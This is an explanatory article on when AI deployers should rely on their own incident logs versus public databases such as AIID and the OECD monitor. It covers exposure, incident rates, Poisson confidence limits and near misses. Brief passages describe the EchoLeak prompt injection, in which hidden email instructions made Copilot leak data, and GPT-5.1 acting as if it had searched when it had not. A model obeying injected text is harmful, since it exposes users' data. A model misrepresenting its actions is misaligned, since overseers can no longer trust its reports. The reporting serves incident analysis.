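# When AI deployers should trust their own incident logs over shared incident databases

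## The two kinds of record and what a deployer asks of them

An AI incident record is a collection of cases in which an AI system did harm or came close to doing it. A company can keep one for the systems it runs. Researchers and international bodies compile public ones, mostly from news reports. An organisation that wants to foresee what its AI system may do wrong next year can consult either kind. Its own record covers the same system in the same setting, but usually contains few cases. The shared collections contain thousands, but these involve other organisations' systems and include only cases that somebody made public. When the two kinds of record support different conclusions, a risk manager has to decide which to believe on which questions.

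The organisation facing this choice is a *deployer*, which uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its customers. The *developer* is the company that built the underlying model. The nearest term in European law is "provider". One company may be both, as Snap is for the My AI chatbot in Snapchat.

Sources define "deployer" differently. The AI Incident Database (AIID), one of the main public collections, counts anyone who intentionally used the system in the event as a deployer, including attackers (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). Under the EU AI Act, a person who uses a chatbot privately is not a deployer. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared thousands of incidents with companies' securities filings. They had to reassign the roles because AIID had listed the hackers who exploited a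 Meta system as deployers alongside Meta. A bank that searches AIID by deployer to find its peers will also get fraudsters listed as deployers.

In an invented example, a regional bank puts an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about accounts, cards and loans. The model comes from an outside developer, and the bank is the deployer. In its first year the assistant handles 400,000 conversations, and the bank confirms two cases in which wrong advice harmed a customer. The bank wants to know what to expect in the second year.

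### What counts as an incident

An *incident* is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have led to harm but didn't, either because somebody caught it or by chance. The bodies that collect or regulate incidents define them differently, and the invented bank's two cases would count as incidents under some of those definitions but not others.

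AIID covers any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The harms are "alleged" because the editors record what public sources report and do not rule on whether it is true. "Near harm" is narrower than "near miss" because something outside the system has to have prevented the damage. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, Atherton and McGregor count a near harm. They usually do not count one if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, or if a chatbot gives a wrong answer that nobody relies on. Much of what the invented bank would want to learn from is wrong answers that its own filter blocked or that customers ignored. These belong in its log as near misses but would rarely get into AIID.

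The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reserves the word "incident" for actual harm. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists four kinds: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A "hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. The term is broader than "near miss" because nothing needs to have gone wrong yet. On 1 December 2026, the entries in the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) included a warning from Denmark's central bank about AI-driven cyber risk and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit.

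The EU AI Act defines only a "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leaves out near misses. The narrow definition is unsurprising because its purpose is to trigger a legal duty to notify the authorities, with deadlines of between two and fifteen days. If a customer loses a few hundred euros because a chatbot misinformed her, AIID could record the harm and it arguably fits the OECD's wording, but it would almost certainly not be a serious incident under the Act.

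"Incident" has yet another meaning in aviation, a field from which AI safety researchers borrow a good deal. According to the AI Incident Database's criteria page, an aviation "accident" is an event that does substantial damage, and an "incident" is one that substantially raised the risk of an accident. An aviation incident is therefore closer to what a bank calls a near miss.

Two records that use the same definition of harm may still count incidents differently. A deployer will normally log each affected conversation, while a public database may record a whole episode as one incident. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users who had come to them for support. They found twelve entries for 2025 and estimated that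 these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, because a few entries described large groups of users. Counts from such a database and a deployer's log should therefore not be compared without checking what each counts as an incident.

### One failure in two records

Suppose that in one of the invented bank's two cases, a customer asks whether she can repay her loan early without a fee. The assistant tries to look up her contract, but the lookup service rejects the request because it has received too many that minute. The assistant then answers from general knowledge that early repayment is free. She repays, and the bank charges her a fee. The mechanism comes from *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which describes a support agent that falls back on generic advice whenever it cannot reach a customer's order history.

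If the bank keeps the kind of log that Ezell and colleagues recommend, it has a record of the customer's question, the bank's standing instructions to the assistant, the attempted lookup with its error code, the model's written reasoning if the developer exposes it, the answer, the time, and the model's exact version and settings. An engineer can identify the cause from the error code. She can also search the other 399,999 conversations for the same error followed by a confident answer, to find near misses that no customer complained about. If a change log shows that the bank altered the lookup service in March, she can check whether the errors began then.

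The same failure enters a public database only if somebody outside the bank writes about it, such as a journalist, a regulator or a lawyer filing a claim. An AIID editor would then give it a cautious title, such as "Regional Bank's Chatbot Reportedly Misinformed Customer About Loan Fee", and a neutral description of about 500 characters. The editor would add the date, name the developer, the deployer, the harmed party and the system, and attach the article. The entry would omit the failed lookup unless the reporter had learned of it. A reader at another bank would learn that assistants can get loan fees wrong, but not whether her own assistant has the same fault.

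EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much this limits an investigator. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the vulnerability, Microsoft fixed it, and public advisories described what had happened. From those advisories, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's surrounding software had failed to filter the malicious input, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a genuine request or had recognised them as foreign and complied anyway. Each possibility calls for a different fix. To determine which occurred, they write, an investigator would need the email itself, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of changes to Copilot's defences.

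### The public databases and the confidential pool

Editors at the Responsible AI Collaborative maintain the AI Incident Database (AIID). The group takes submissions from the public and checks each against its guide. In September 2026, the newest entry on the database's front page was number 1,697, and the newest source document was number 7,977. The totals are probably a little lower, since editors retire duplicates.

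AIM is largely automatic, and the OECD neither buys private data for it nor sends out investigators. A commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them by event; about 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. Language models sort these into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter, and another model writes the title, summary, type of harm and severity from three leading articles. In early December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards. This total overstates the number of distinct incidents because it includes hazards and because, the OECD says, news that arrives more than four days after an event is likely to appear as a separate entry. In September 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues screened the records for cases where harm had occurred and an AI system had contributed to it, then merged duplicates across three databases. AIM supplied 6,129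 incidents that the other two lacked. That is under a third of the December total, though three months' growth and the overlap with the other databases account for part of the gap.

The third database was AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and is now an open, manually curated repository. It includes controversies as well as harms. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used 1,478 of its entries to study how organisations respond to incidents.

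The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds no cases to those in the other three databases. It uses a language model to label each AIID report by risk, cause and harm, and to score its severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in ten categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents and advises readers to treat patterns in them as indicative. Because the tracker relies on AIID's reports, it can't independently confirm a trend that a deployer finds in AIID.

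All of these depend on what becomes public, which biases them. In a *confidential pool*, by contrast, members share internal incident data under rules that protect their identity, so each can learn from the others' logs without exposing its own. For example, the non-profit MITRE runs a site where companies can confidentially report attacks on AI systems (Anti-Corruption Report, *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*).

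### Depth, breadth and four questions

Insurers have to price AI failures, so they have thought about what each kind of record lacks. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write that responsible developers and deployers keep detailed logs of their own systems' failures, but that these logs are siloed and lack breadth. Academic groups and non-profits, they write, have broader collections but rely on public information alone, which is biased and too coarse for setting prices. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk and would gain from better data, but the EchoLeak case supports his description.

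However, a log provides this depth only for as long as it is kept. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developers kept nothing. If the invented bank relied on its developer's storage and the customer complained after two months, the bank would have little evidence beyond her complaint.

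Trout and colleagues define the loss data that insurers need as data on "what goes wrong, why, how often, and at what cost". A deployer asks the same four questions, and the better record may differ from question to question.

Shared databases show the kinds of harm that can occur far better than a deployer's own log, because they cover more cases. Two cases can illustrate two kinds at most. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, cyberattacks, privacy and health. In AIID, the invented bank might find a case in which an attacker manipulated a support chatbot into handing over control of an account, a danger that nothing in the bank's own first year had suggested. Bias matters little here, because one credible case is enough to show that a kind of harm can occur.

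Estimating how often harm occurs requires knowing how much a system was used. The invented bank knows that its two incidents came out of 400,000 conversations, but a reader of a public database hardly ever knows how much use produced the cases in it. As Mengesha and colleagues note, a count alone mixes the frequency of harm with the amount of use and with people's readiness to report. The bank's log therefore has the right kind of data for such an estimate, though it is less clear whether two incidents are enough.

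The right source on severity depends on whether the bank is estimating the cost of an ordinary failure or the worst that could happen. For ordinary costs, such as a refunded fee or an hour of a complaint handler's time, the bank's own files are the natural source. The public record is poor on these, partly because many disputes end in private settlements. But two mild cases can't show the bank how bad a failure could get. Trout and colleagues find that the most serious reported harm rose from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025, an increase that no single deployer's log would have shown.

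Finding the cause of a failure mostly requires detailed records. Ezell and colleagues describe two crashes involving the same model of self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after the system misread a stop sign. A coarse public taxonomy could classify both as collisions with similar injuries, although an engineer would fix them differently. Yet a deployer's log covers only the deployer's own part of the system. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and even OpenAI could only hypothesize about which combination of training changes had caused it. A business running its assistant on that model could have seen in its logs that the tone had changed and when, but not the training changes behind it.

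## Exposure: why a count of incidents is not a rate

The invented bank confirmed two incidents in 400,000 conversations, or five per million. Suppose customers take to the assistant, and in its second year the bank confirms three incidents in 1.2 million conversations. The count has risen by half, but the rate has halved, to 2.5 per million. A risk manager who saw only the counts would think the assistant was getting worse. (Whether anyone should read much into the difference between two events and three is another matter.)

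The conversations here are the *exposure*, the amount of use in which harm could have occurred. The *incident rate* is the number of incidents divided by the exposure. Since no record is complete, the number that a reader sees also depends on the *detection share*, the fraction of the incidents that occurred which the record contains:

recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × detection share

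If a public database gains 10 entries on bank chatbots one year and 30 the next, banks may be using chatbots three times as much, the chatbots may be three times as harmful per conversation, or journalists may be three times as likely to write about them. Any combination of changes that multiplies to three would also fit, and a reader can't tell from the entries which explanation is right. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, warn that unless analysts work extremely hard to find out how widely AI is used, incident reports will probably lead people to mistake growing use of AI for growing danger.

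### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues designed their framework for the usual case, in which nobody publishes the exposure. The analyst begins by writing a "monitoring question" with four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. The invented bank might ask, "When customers ask the assistant about a loan, in how many conversations per year does a wrong answer cost the customer money?" To write the question, the analyst has to decide which conversations belong in the denominator.

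Next, the analyst estimates total harm and total exposure for each of two periods. Mengesha and colleagues grade these estimates in four tiers. The best evidence is a direct reading from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources into an estimate or, if that isn't possible, asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than two orders of magnitude, the analyst abstains. News-based incident databases mostly supply a lower bound on total harm, because true harm can't be smaller than the harm on record. The final result gets the same confidence grade as its weakest estimate.

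The analyst then compares the two trends. If harm is growing faster than exposure, harm per exposure is rising. The framework labels a case "escalating" when exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, which calls for an urgent response. A case is "mitigating" when exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, a sign that safeguards may be working. It is "concentrating" when fewer people face the harm but each of them is more likely than before to suffer it, and "receding" when both measures are falling. If the analyst can't establish the direction of either trend, the case is "unclassifiable".

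Mengesha and colleagues tried the framework on harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm, which they had also searched for in AIID. No source counts these conversations, so they estimated their number from published figures. They started with OpenAI's report that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to all US chatbot users, whose weekly number they put at 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. To estimate harm, they multiplied each month's conversations by the share in which the chatbot responded badly. They based this share on OpenAI's figures too: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

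| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in AIID | 2 | 12 | ×6 |
| Matching entries in AIM | 8 | 77 | ×9.6 |
| Individual cases in AIM, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | ×3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | ×1.7 |
| Estimated conversations at risk | 4 million | 12 million | ×3 |
| Harmful conversations per 100 at risk | 60 | 33 | ×0.56 |

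Every count rose, but harm per exposure fell by about 44%. The paper inverts the fraction in this calculation, giving it as 3/1.7 = 0.55. The correct fraction, 1.7/3, is close to 0.55, so the conclusion still holds.

This conclusion is not firm, though. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They simulated many combinations of these errors and moved weight to "unclassifiable" where the direction of a trend was in doubt. "Mitigating" received 58.6% of the weight, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. With these error factors, their formula gives a range from a fall of about 80% in harm per exposure to a rise of about 70%.

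The estimate also depends on fewer sources than the table suggests. Because they calculated harm from exposure, the number of users largely cancels out of the ratio. The 60% for 2024 is the share of bad responses that they assumed, and the 33% for 2025 is an average of the three later shares, weighted by traffic. The estimated improvement therefore comes from OpenAI's assessment of its own models on "challenging" conversations, which they applied to every competitor. If other companies' chatbots improved less, the true fall was smaller than estimated.

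Annual totals also hide changes within the year. The same inputs give about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 and about 29,000 in December 2025, although the number of users had grown sevenfold. Total harm was higher in 2025 because for most of the year use was growing and the models had not yet improved. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses a rise that reverses within a single period.

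### An index for frontier AI

In an appendix to their insurance report, Trout and colleagues tried to develop a broader measure, equivalent to deaths per vehicle mile, for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Nobody has the data for an absolute rate, so they compared only how fast incidents and usage had grown since 2023.

The incident index averages four series: lawsuits, AIID's entries on generative AI, and safety disclosures from OpenAI and from Anthropic, such as banned accounts and reports of child-abuse material. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on access to models, which is counted twice. With 2023 set to 1, the incident index reached 3.77 in 2025 and the usage index reached 19.26. Incidents per unit of usage thus fell to 19.6% of their 2023 level.

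This decline doesn't depend on any one series. When Trout and colleagues removed each in turn, the 2025 ratio stayed between 11.2% and 30.9%. When they removed two at a time, 44 of the 45 combinations still showed a decline. The exception relied on company disclosures that mostly lacked data for 2023.

It is less clear what the ratio measures, since a banned account is misuse that somebody caught and a lawsuit is an allegation. The ratio also depends heavily on the choice of usage figure. AIID's incidents relative to business spending fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level in two years. The only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message, fell only to 87.5% of its 2024 level in 2025. Trout and colleagues think OpenAI may have found more violations because it invested more in looking for them.

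Trout and colleagues suspect the opposite problem in AIID, that fewer AI failures make the news as they become routine. The number of recorded incidents is the product of exposure, the incident rate and the share of incidents detected, so dividing it by exposure still leaves the incident rate multiplied by the detection share. If that share is shrinking, the ratio falls even when harm per use stays the same. Trout and colleagues therefore call their result directional, and it rests on only three annual data points. A deployer can use it as a reason not to infer growing danger from growing databases, but not as a rate for its own system.

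### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars come much closer to having a proper rate, because miles measure exposure and companies must report crashes by law. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, first issued in 2021 by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, covers crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Named manufacturers and operators have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. They report less serious crashes monthly.

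Companies that report crashes to NHTSA do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA therefore warns that it has not adjusted its counts for exposure, and that a company may have more crashes because its vehicles drive many more miles.

Mengesha and colleagues took the missing mileage figures from an industry association and from Waymo, the largest US operator. Their data showed 537 crashes over about 57 million miles in 2024 and 1,021 crashes over about 187 million miles in 2025. Crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles, and "mitigating" received 91% of the weight.

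However, the reporting rules changed halfway through 2025. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the earlier version of the order covered all crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. Since 16 June 2025, operators usually need not report a crash in which another car hits a self-driving one and does less than $1,000 of damage. NHTSA also stopped asking several companies to report the same crash. Both changes lower the count without making anyone safer, and Mengesha and colleagues do not adjust for them. The new rules could plausibly explain part of the fall. To explain all of it, they would have to account for about 740 missing reports, because at the 2024 rate there would have been about 1,760 crashes in 2025.

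For more precise rates one has to go to an operator that publishes its mileage. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and compares its crashes with an estimate for human drivers on similar streets:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
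| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The human column takes more work to calculate than Waymo's own. It starts from police-reported crashes and miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same cities, excluding freeways. Because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others and a taxi fleet goes where its passengers are, Waymo reweights the human crash rate to match the areas where its cars drive most. Crash rates also differ between cities. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a fleet that moved from Phoenix to San Francisco could have more crashes per mile without driving any worse.

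Waymo also raises the human benchmark for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to roughly 74%. The company notes that underreporting may vary from city to city.

Waymo has an interest in the result, but it lists the federal report numbers behind its crash data so that others can repeat the analysis. The estimate has also been steady. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles. Insurance claims, which do not depend on police reports, were also lower. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population, according to an analysis summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of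 Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

News-based counts compare poorly with such data. California requires companies testing autonomous vehicles to report both collisions and miles, so Abraham and colleagues could check AIID against an official record. Between January 2019 and February 2025, AIID added zero to four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two series were barely correlated (r = 0.12), and allowing for reporting delays hardly improved the correlation. From December 2020 to November 2024, the period with mileage data, the raw count was flat while the rate per mile declined, though not statistically significantly.

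Although the database could not supply a rate, it did help them identify changes in exposure. Incidents in a new place or with a new operator marked expansions in deployment, such as Cruise's arrival in California in 2022.

### Does only the deployer know its exposure?

If only the deployer knows how much its system is used, a rate can be calculated only from its own log. This is nearly true for the invented bank, since no public source gives the number of conversations other banks' assistants handled.

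But outsiders sometimes do know the exposure. Waymo publishes its miles, and OpenAI has published enough about ChatGPT for Mengesha and colleagues to attempt their estimate. Such figures usually describe an entire platform, though, and the share of ChatGPT users who discuss suicide doesn't help a bank. Many companies publish nothing comparable. For example, as of May 2026, Google had not released the equivalent share for Gemini. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to approximate exposure using the number of stars users had given eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. What outsiders can know depends largely on the reporting rules. California requires companies to report miles, unlike the federal order, and a confidential pool could likewise require its members to submit conversation counts along with their incidents.

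Estimating a trend takes less information than estimating a rate. If a database captures 2% of incidents in both years, the 2% cancels when one year is divided by the other, so the analyst needs only the growth in exposure, not its level. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that trends are more robust than absolute estimates. Their reasoning is sound if the bias stays the same, but the federal crash order shows how easily that condition fails, even in an official record. With news coverage, nobody announces when the threshold changes. A deployer can use an outside trend where the collection rules have been stable and somebody has measured the growth in use. Most kinds of AI harm don't currently meet both conditions.

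The deployer may also have chosen the wrong unit. Suppose both of the invented bank's incidents concerned loans, and only 20,000 of its 400,000 conversations did. The rate is five incidents per million conversations overall but 100 per million loan conversations. If an advertising campaign triples the loan conversations to 60,000 while the total stays at 400,000, the bank would expect two incidents using the first rate and six using the second. The bank can avoid this mistake if it thinks to sort its conversations by topic.

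Even a well-chosen unit doesn't guarantee a stable rate. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) splits the expected loss per decision into three factors: the probability that the system fails, the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the average severity of the harm. If the invented bank stopped having employees check the model's answers about loans, its incident rate would rise even though the model failed as often as before. Last year's rate would then be a poor forecast, however accurately the bank had counted its conversations.

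Rates are even harder to calculate for deliberate attacks, because the relevant exposure is the number of attempts. Mengesha and colleagues tried to establish whether AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms were causing more data breaches. In the best available source, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year while the total for the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They attributed the fall mainly to noise and changes in who contributed data. No source counted the attacks, since many failed attempts go unreported, so they did not draw a conclusion. The invented bank has much the same problem with its own log, which records how many conversations took place but not how many were attempts at fraud. A year without a successful attack may mean that the bank's defences held or that few people tried.

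Finally, a company can have ample data on use and still not learn of the harm. In comments on the federal crash order, Consumer Reports (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system. Ford was already collecting vehicle data to evaluate the system, but had not designed the collection to transmit information about crashes. It learned of one death two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other after a month, when federal investigators contacted it. The invented bank's five per million is likewise a rate of *confirmed* incidents, and the true rate is higher if some customers lost money and never complained.

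## What a handful of incidents can show

Suppose every customer harmed by the invented bank's assistant complained, so the bank's log is complete. The rate of five incidents per million conversations, or 0.5 per 100,000, is still only an estimate. An assistant with twice or half that true rate could have produced the same count by chance. To judge how far off the estimate may be, the bank needs a model of how much the count of a rare event varies by chance.

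### The Poisson model

The usual choice is the Poisson distribution. If a system produces μ incidents in an average year, the probability that it produces exactly y in a given year is

P(y) = e^(−μ) × μ^y / y!

McGill University's *The Poisson Distribution* (2003), a set of course notes, derives the formula by assuming that each of n conversations goes wrong independently with the same small probability π. The chance that none goes wrong is then (1 − π)^n. When n is large and π is small, this is very nearly e^(−μ), where μ = nπ. The chances of one, two or more incidents follow the same way.

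A classic illustration of the Poisson model is the number of soldiers killed by horse kicks in ten army corps over twenty years. The 122 deaths in 200 corps-years average 0.61 per corps per year. At that rate, the model predicts about 109 corps-years with no deaths, 66 with one and 20 with two. The actual counts were 109, 65 and 22.

The calculation still works when the probabilities are unequal, for example when questions about loans are riskier than questions about cards, because the sum of several Poisson counts is also a Poisson count. The independence assumption matters more. In an example from the McGill notes, the number of plane crashes per year fits the model fairly well, but the number of people killed in them does not, because one crash kills many people at once.

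A faulty model update can do the same to the bank's log. Suppose the developer changes the model on a Monday, and from then until the bank notices on Friday, the assistant wrongly tells everyone who asks that early repayment is free. Thirty customers lose money. The log contains thirty incidents but only one failure, and a calculation that treats the incidents as independent will make the bank far too sure of its incident rate. The bank would do better to count failures and separately estimate how many customers each one harms. The compound Poisson model does this, and *Applying the compound Poisson process model to the reporting of injury-related mortality* uses it for deaths from injuries.

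Updates can bring new faults. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe one that appeared with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They also found that rates of misbehaviour drift while a model is in service. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though OpenAI's adjustments to its system prompts may explain some of that variation. A bank that applies one rate to a whole year therefore averages over changes it may not know about.

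### Two incidents, or none

Under this model, the bank can calculate which true rates are compatible with two incidents. McGill University's *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* sets out the exact method. The lower limit is the expected count at which the probability of two or more incidents would be 2.5%. The upper limit is the expected count at which the probability of two or fewer would be 2.5%. These limits are 0.24 and 7.22. The bank had 400,000 conversations, so it divides both by four to get a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 1.8 incidents per 100,000.

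The upper limit is thirty times the lower one. In years of the same size, the bank should expect seven incidents a year if the true rate is near the upper limit, and one every four years if it is near the lower limit.

More exposure narrows the interval even when the estimated rate stays the same, as *Calculating and Comparing the Annualized Relapse Rate and Estimating the Confidence Interval* explains for relapses in neurological disease. For the invented bank, progress would be slow:

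| Incidents | Conversations | Years at the bank's volume | 95% interval per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400,000 | 1 | 0.06–1.8 |
| 10 | 2 million | 5 | 0.24–0.92 |
| 20 | 4 million | 10 | 0.31–0.77 |
| 30 | 6 million | 15 | 0.34–0.71 |

The same reasoning applies to the bank's imagined second year, in which three incidents in 1.2 million conversations seemed to halve the rate. The first year had a quarter of the two years' conversations, so if the true rate never changed, each of the five incidents had a one-in-four chance of falling in that year. There is a 37% chance that at least two of them would, so the apparent improvement is very weak evidence of a real one. If the volume had stayed at 400,000, no second-year count from zero to nine confirmed incidents would have been strong evidence of a change.

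If the first year had produced no incidents, the estimated rate would be zero, which isn't credible, but the bank could still calculate an upper bound. The chance of no incidents is e^(−μ), where μ is the expected count. Setting that chance to 5% gives μ = 2.996, or roughly 3. Dividing by the exposure gives the *rule of three*: after n conversations without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/n. For the bank that is 3/400,000, or 0.75 per 100,000. A bank that wants more confidence can replace the 3 with a larger number, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* notes for medical trials. At 99% confidence the number is 4.6, and the bound rises to 1.15 per 100,000.

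A year without incidents would not even rule out the rate of 0.5 that the bank estimated from its two incidents, because an assistant with that rate has such a year about one time in seven.

Drug researchers routinely use the rule of three. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* uses it to calculate that if none of 1,250 patients on the painkiller had liver trouble, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000, with 95% confidence. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply the same arithmetic to language models, calculating that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one case of a behaviour whose true rate is 0.003%.

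When a side effect turns up only after a drug is on the market, regulatory guidance tells companies to estimate its frequency by applying the rule of three to the trials in which nobody saw it. The guidance advises against using the rate of volunteered reports, which resemble the entries in a public incident database. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, applying the rule this way can make the effect look more common than it is. A deployer with a clean record over 10,000 conversations has an upper bound of 30 per 100,000, forty times the bank's, because it has seen so few conversations. The bound also assumes that somebody would have noticed an incident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long.

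### Comparing two versions

Suppose the bank's assistant has a true rate of 1.0 incident per 100,000 conversations, and the developer offers a new version with a true rate of 0.5. How many conversations would the bank need on each version to detect the improvement? A common standard is a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power).

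A convenient property of Poisson counts makes this easy to work out. The square root of a count has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever the expected count, provided it isn't too small (McGill University gives this as a standard approximation). The variance of one square root is therefore a quarter, and that of the difference between two is a half. To meet the standard, the expected difference has to be 2.8 standard deviations, of which 1.96 guard against false alarms and 0.84 provide the power. The square of 2.8 is about 7.85. If r₁ and r₂ are the two rates, the number of conversations needed on each version is

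N = 7.85 × 0.5 / (√r₁ − √r₂)²

With incident rates of 0.00001 and 0.000005, N is about 4.6 million conversations on each version. The bank would expect 46 incidents on the old version and 23 on the new one. At 400,000 conversations a year, it would need more than eleven years of traffic on each version, and the developer would almost certainly have withdrawn both by then.

Large differences are easier to see. If an update made the assistant ten times worse, raising the rate from 0.5 to 5 per 100,000, the bank would need about 170,000 conversations on each version, or five months of traffic, to detect the change. This estimate is rough because the formula is only approximate for such small counts. The bank can use its incident count to detect a drastic deterioration, but not to determine whether an ordinary update made the assistant somewhat safer or more dangerous.

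### The losses that are not in the log

Severity is harder to estimate than frequency, because a few extreme cases can account for most of the cost. Suppose that 49 of every 50 incidents cost the invented bank €200 and the fiftieth, perhaps a leak of many customers' data, costs €500,000. The average incident then costs about €10,200. But there is a 96% chance that neither of the bank's two incidents is an expensive one, so that the average in its log is €200. A bank relying on that log would budget €400 a year, although its long-run average cost is about €20,400 a year.

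Waiting for more incidents doesn't help much, because at two a year the bank would need about 17 years to have an even chance of seeing one of the expensive cases. In the meantime it can apply the rule of three to those cases, but a year without a €500,000 loss excludes only rates above 0.75 per 100,000 conversations, or three such losses a year.

### Near misses as extra data

Near misses are attractive as evidence because they are much more common than incidents. Suppose that in the year it had two incidents, the bank also logged 200 wrong answers that its filter or staff caught. The 95% interval around that count extends only about 14% either way. If near misses and incidents rise and fall together, the bank can compare versions by their near misses. To distinguish a rate of 100 near misses per 100,000 conversations from a rate of 50, it needs about 46,000 conversations on each version,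 or six weeks of traffic.

To estimate harm from near misses, the bank needs to know how many near misses occur for each incident. Its ratio of 100 to one is based on the same two incidents as its incident rate, so it is about as uncertain. The bank can compare two versions without knowing the exact ratio, but only if the ratio is the same for both.

The belief in a stable ratio goes back to H. W. Heinrich, who studied industrial accident records from insurance companies in the 1930s. He found one death or serious injury for every 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury, according to *A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle*. People came to call this a law, although it was only an estimate. Frank Bird tested it more than thirty years later on 1,753,498 accident reports, according to *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive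 care.

Safety researchers still disagree about Heinrich's theory. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* cites both critics who blame accidents on poor management systems rather than individuals' actions and a statistical study that supports the theory for occupational accidents. Researchers also define near misses differently. *Influence of communication determinants on safety commitment in a high-risk workplace* found that some count only events that happened without doing harm, while others include hazardous conditions in which nothing has happened yet. If a deployer switched from the narrower definition to the wider one, its ratio of near misses to accidents would jump even though the danger hadn't changed.

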